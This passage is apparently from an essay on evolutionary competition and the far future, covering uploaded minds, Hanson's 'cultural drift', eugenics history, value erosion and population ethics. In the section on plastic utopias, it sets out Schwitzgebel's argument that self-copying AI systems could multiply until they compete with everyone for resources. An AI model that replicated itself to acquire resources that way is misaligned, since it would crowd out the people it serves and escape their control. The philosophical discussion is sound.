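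Alexander expects employers to go beyond choosing people who like work. A stimulant such as Adderall helps people concentrate, and its main drawbacks are addiction and harm to the body. An upload has no body, and its owner can restore it from a backup if something goes wrong. Employers could therefore keep uploaded workers on the equivalent of a stimulant so their minds never wandered. An employer who controlled the part of a worker's mind that produces pleasure could make her want nothing except the task in front of her. Alexander considers this worse than slavery. Even if 99% of people refused such changes, copies of the other 1% could do all the work.

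Alexander fears that the economy would end up serving nobody. A firm that makes batteries for family cars could replace its workers with robots and its managers with software. Banks run by software could then buy out the human shareholders, and the batteries could go into automated lorries that carry materials to other automated firms. Output would keep growing, but nobody would be driving a child to football practice. He sees little difference between this economy and one full of uploads who can think only about work.

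In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that people already admire workaholics such as Alexander, who wrote long essays while working full time as a psychiatrist. He also thinks that removing everything but work from uploads' lives would make them less productive, because breaks improve performance even in motivated workers, a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses, and love and friendship help people form useful alliances. These habits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expects employers to adapt them rather than remove them all.

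This is a good reason to expect the first uploads to remain recognisably human. It is weaker over longer periods because, as one of Hanson's readers pointed out, anyone who found a way to run an equally good worker on 10% less computing power could take over a whole industry. After many such improvements, daydreaming would survive only if nothing else did the same job with less computing power. Hanson says he isn't offering long-term assurances, and that it is reasonable to worry about what we would lose.

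### The danger of too little selection

Hanson has recently worried more about the opposite danger, that selection has become too weak. He calls this "cultural drift", and explained it in an interview for The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025). In the 1700s, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which faced poverty, war and famine. A village with ruinous customs lost out to its neighbours. Since then, these cultures have merged into nations, and the nations into something close to a single world culture. Wealth now protects people from the results of their mistakes, and people admire those who change customs. Customs therefore change quickly, and little removes the harmful ones.

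To illustrate the danger of having only one culture, suppose that any culture has a 1% chance per century of adopting customs that destroy it. Among a thousand separate cultures, about ten collapse each century, and their neighbours take over the land. If everyone shares one culture, it has an even chance of collapsing within 6,900 years, with no neighbours to take over its land.

Hanson's main example of a harmful change is low fertility, which he attributes to longer schooling, later marriage and weaker religion, among other trends. He thinks ancient Greece and Rome declined in the same way. The Roman parallel is loose, since the emperor Augustus penalised childless citizens more than 450 years before the western empire fell.

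If small, fertile groups eventually replace everyone else, selection will have corrected the drift, though perhaps after a long decline. One reader of Overcoming Bias found it extremely implausible that groups like the Amish would take over the world. Whether they would depends largely on how many of their children stay in the group.

Another reader, on Overcoming Bias, asked why we should think today's values better than those that culture will produce later. Someone answered that passengers who see an iceberg ahead should steer away from it. That is a fair reply about customs that would end humanity, because nobody's values would survive. It doesn't apply to a custom that merely leaves one culture smaller than another, since people in a small, happy country have no obvious reason to envy those in a large, miserable one.

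Restoring the old kind of selection would be a terrible remedy, since it worked partly through famine and war. It may also be unnecessary. A comment on Overcoming Bias suggested that what Hanson calls drift often looks like individuals benefiting themselves at their group's expense. Groups can discourage that through laws or pressure from neighbours, as well as through harsher competition with other groups.

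### Neo Social Darwinism

In *Neo Social Darwinism* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson proposed that people should use evolutionary theory to plan for the distant future. Suppose a woman wants people to protect forests long after her death. She has to create something that will last, or that will help create something else that lasts. Natural selection is the main explanation of which things last, so she should take it into account. The people most likely to protect forests in the future are people like her, so she might do best to help people like her multiply.

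Described this way, selection is only a guide to means, and a humanist could use it as readily as anyone else, as Christiano's patient altruists already do. But Hanson adds that people are bad at telling their most important means from their ultimate ends, so evolving well "will seem a lot like an ultimate end". Someone who began multiplying in order to save the forests might eventually forget that purpose.

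The older social Darwinism is a warning about how people use such ideas. Supporters of forced sterilisation appealed openly to heredity and selection. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000, and later murdered disabled people in hospitals and institutions. Hanson denies that evolutionary thinking caused the Nazis' crimes, and historians disagree about how much it contributed, but its connection to sterilisation is much harder to deny.

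Supporters of eugenics also misused the idea of fitness. They complained that "unfit" people were having too many children, but in Darwin's sense people who leave many surviving children are fit. They called people unfit because they disapproved of them, and their judgements were often wrong. In 1927, the United States Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise a young woman named Carrie Buck. Officials had labelled her, her mother and her baby daughter feeble-minded, but the daughter later made her school's honour roll.

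Hanson argues that his version doesn't obviously recommend war, racism or genocide. Aggressors risk retaliation, their victims might have been useful allies, and a culture may do better by keeping its principles even when it could gain by breaking them. But he can't guarantee that his version would never recommend such things. For most people, this is a decisive objection to treating fitness as the final standard, since they condemn genocide whether or not it would succeed.

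He also thinks it makes less sense to call morality independent of evolution now that we know each culture's morals evolved. A reader answered that people learned physics through a cultural process too, and the truths of physics don't depend on it. This comparison will persuade only those who believe in moral truths. But even someone who doesn't believe in them can still hate cruelty after learning that her hatred of it came from her ancestors' success.

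### Something to strive for

Competition might make life better by giving people something to do. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "plastic" world, in which technology can provide almost anything immediately. The inhabitants of such a world might have nothing difficult and important left to achieve.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that such a world would last. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he points out that even perfect technology can't let everybody come first in a contest or control everybody else. Reproduction adds another limit, because once one AI system can copy itself and pass on a stable design, its descendants can multiply until they compete for resources with everyone, including those who don't want to reproduce. Someone who wants to turn a mountain into sweets, for example, might have to compete for it with ten thousand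 other superintelligences.

The inhabitants of this world would at least have something to strive for. Schwitzgebel doesn't assume they would be hostile, since selection might favour loyalty, benevolence or artistic taste, and rivals might cooperate on vast and beautiful projects. He also discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's suggestion that superintelligent AI might not be conscious, because everything would be too easy to require conscious effort. If consciousness depends on effort, competition might help preserve it.

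But people can strive without competing to reproduce. A chess tournament is difficult and only one player can win it, but losing doesn't endanger anyone's family, whereas a parent near subsistence who loses a contest may lose a child. The need for purpose is therefore a reason to want challenges, which a wealthy society could also provide. Schwitzgebel argues more convincingly that a leisured world would be unstable if even one lineage were free to keep multiplying.

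### When a good future counts as a catastrophe

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Value erosion could meet this definition without making anyone miserable. Assadi argues that value erosion only has to leave the future far worse than it could have been.

His argument starts from the enormous range of possible futures, which could differ in how many people live and how well they live. The best might be many times better than a merely good one. Competition has produced many good things, so fitness and goodness may be related, but they are different properties and there is no reason to expect them to match perfectly.

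Suppose there are a thousand possible futures. The best is worth 1,000 points, ten are worth 100 each, and the other 989 are worth one point each. Suppose also that competition favors the better futures, making each of the top eleven fifty times as likely as any of the others. There is still a 64% chance of a one-point future, and the average result is about 66 points, less than 7% of the maximum. But if the best future were worth only two points and the worst still one, even the worst would be half as good as the best, and few people would call that a catastrophe.

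The loss must also be permanent, and Assadi describes two ways it could be. If technology stopped changing, the practices that were most competitive at that point might remain dominant indefinitely. Competition might also change what people want, so that even if they later gained full control of their future, they would choose according to their new values.

Someone who cares mainly that future people have decent lives may find this use of "catastrophe" strange, since it could apply to a galaxy full of contented families. The word fits only if failing to create something much better is a loss comparable to a disaster.

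### Consciousness, numbers and suffering

Whether someone thinks such a world would be bad can depend on their views about consciousness. Caplan thinks that uploads wouldn't be conscious, so his slave society would be a "great outcome", in which humans were rich and the slaves felt no more than paper in a shredder. Bostrom regards a world without consciousness as a catastrophe, but his world contains nobody to enjoy the wealth, whereas Caplan's still contains humans. If Caplan is wrong and uploads are conscious, his slave society would be an atrocity. One of his readers argued that if torture made uploads work harder, that would be a reason to think they felt it. It wouldn't be proof, because an exact emulation would react like a person whether or not it felt anything.

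Even if uploads are conscious, people disagree about how to weigh very many modest lives against fewer excellent ones. In the table below, a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it scores zero.

| World | People | Welfare each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and rich | 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion |
| Crowded, lives barely worth living | 10 trillion | 1 | 10 trillion |
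| Crowded, lives slightly worse than nothing | 10 trillion | −1 | −10 trillion |

Someone who wants the greatest total welfare prefers the crowded world in the second row to the rich one, while someone who wants the highest average prefers the rich one. The total view implies that enough lives barely worth living could be better than a large population of excellent ones, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "Repugnant Conclusion." Both views reject the world in the third row, although each of its inhabitants is only two points worse off than those in the second. In a population this large, small details of an ordinary working day may determine whether the world is wonderful or terrible.

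Asking the inhabitants might not reveal whether their world was a bad one. If employers copied only people who said they loved their work, they would hear few complaints, whatever the copies felt.

For people who think preventing suffering matters most, adding happy lives can't make up for creating miserable ones, so a crowded world is dangerous even if most of its inhabitants are content. Tomasik, who takes suffering especially seriously, would be more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, but doubts that ending competition would end suffering. Pain seems to be important for learning quickly, so designers might include it even in minds that face no rivals. A peaceful civilisation might also run detailed simulations of evolution and repeat the suffering of wild animals on an enormous scale.

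Selection might even remove some kinds of pain. Hanson observes that people can suffer badly from work that doesn't stop them from living long and raising children, and concludes that their pain no longer serves its evolutionary purpose. Minds adapted to such work might not suffer from it, but they would still feel pain wherever it helped them compete.
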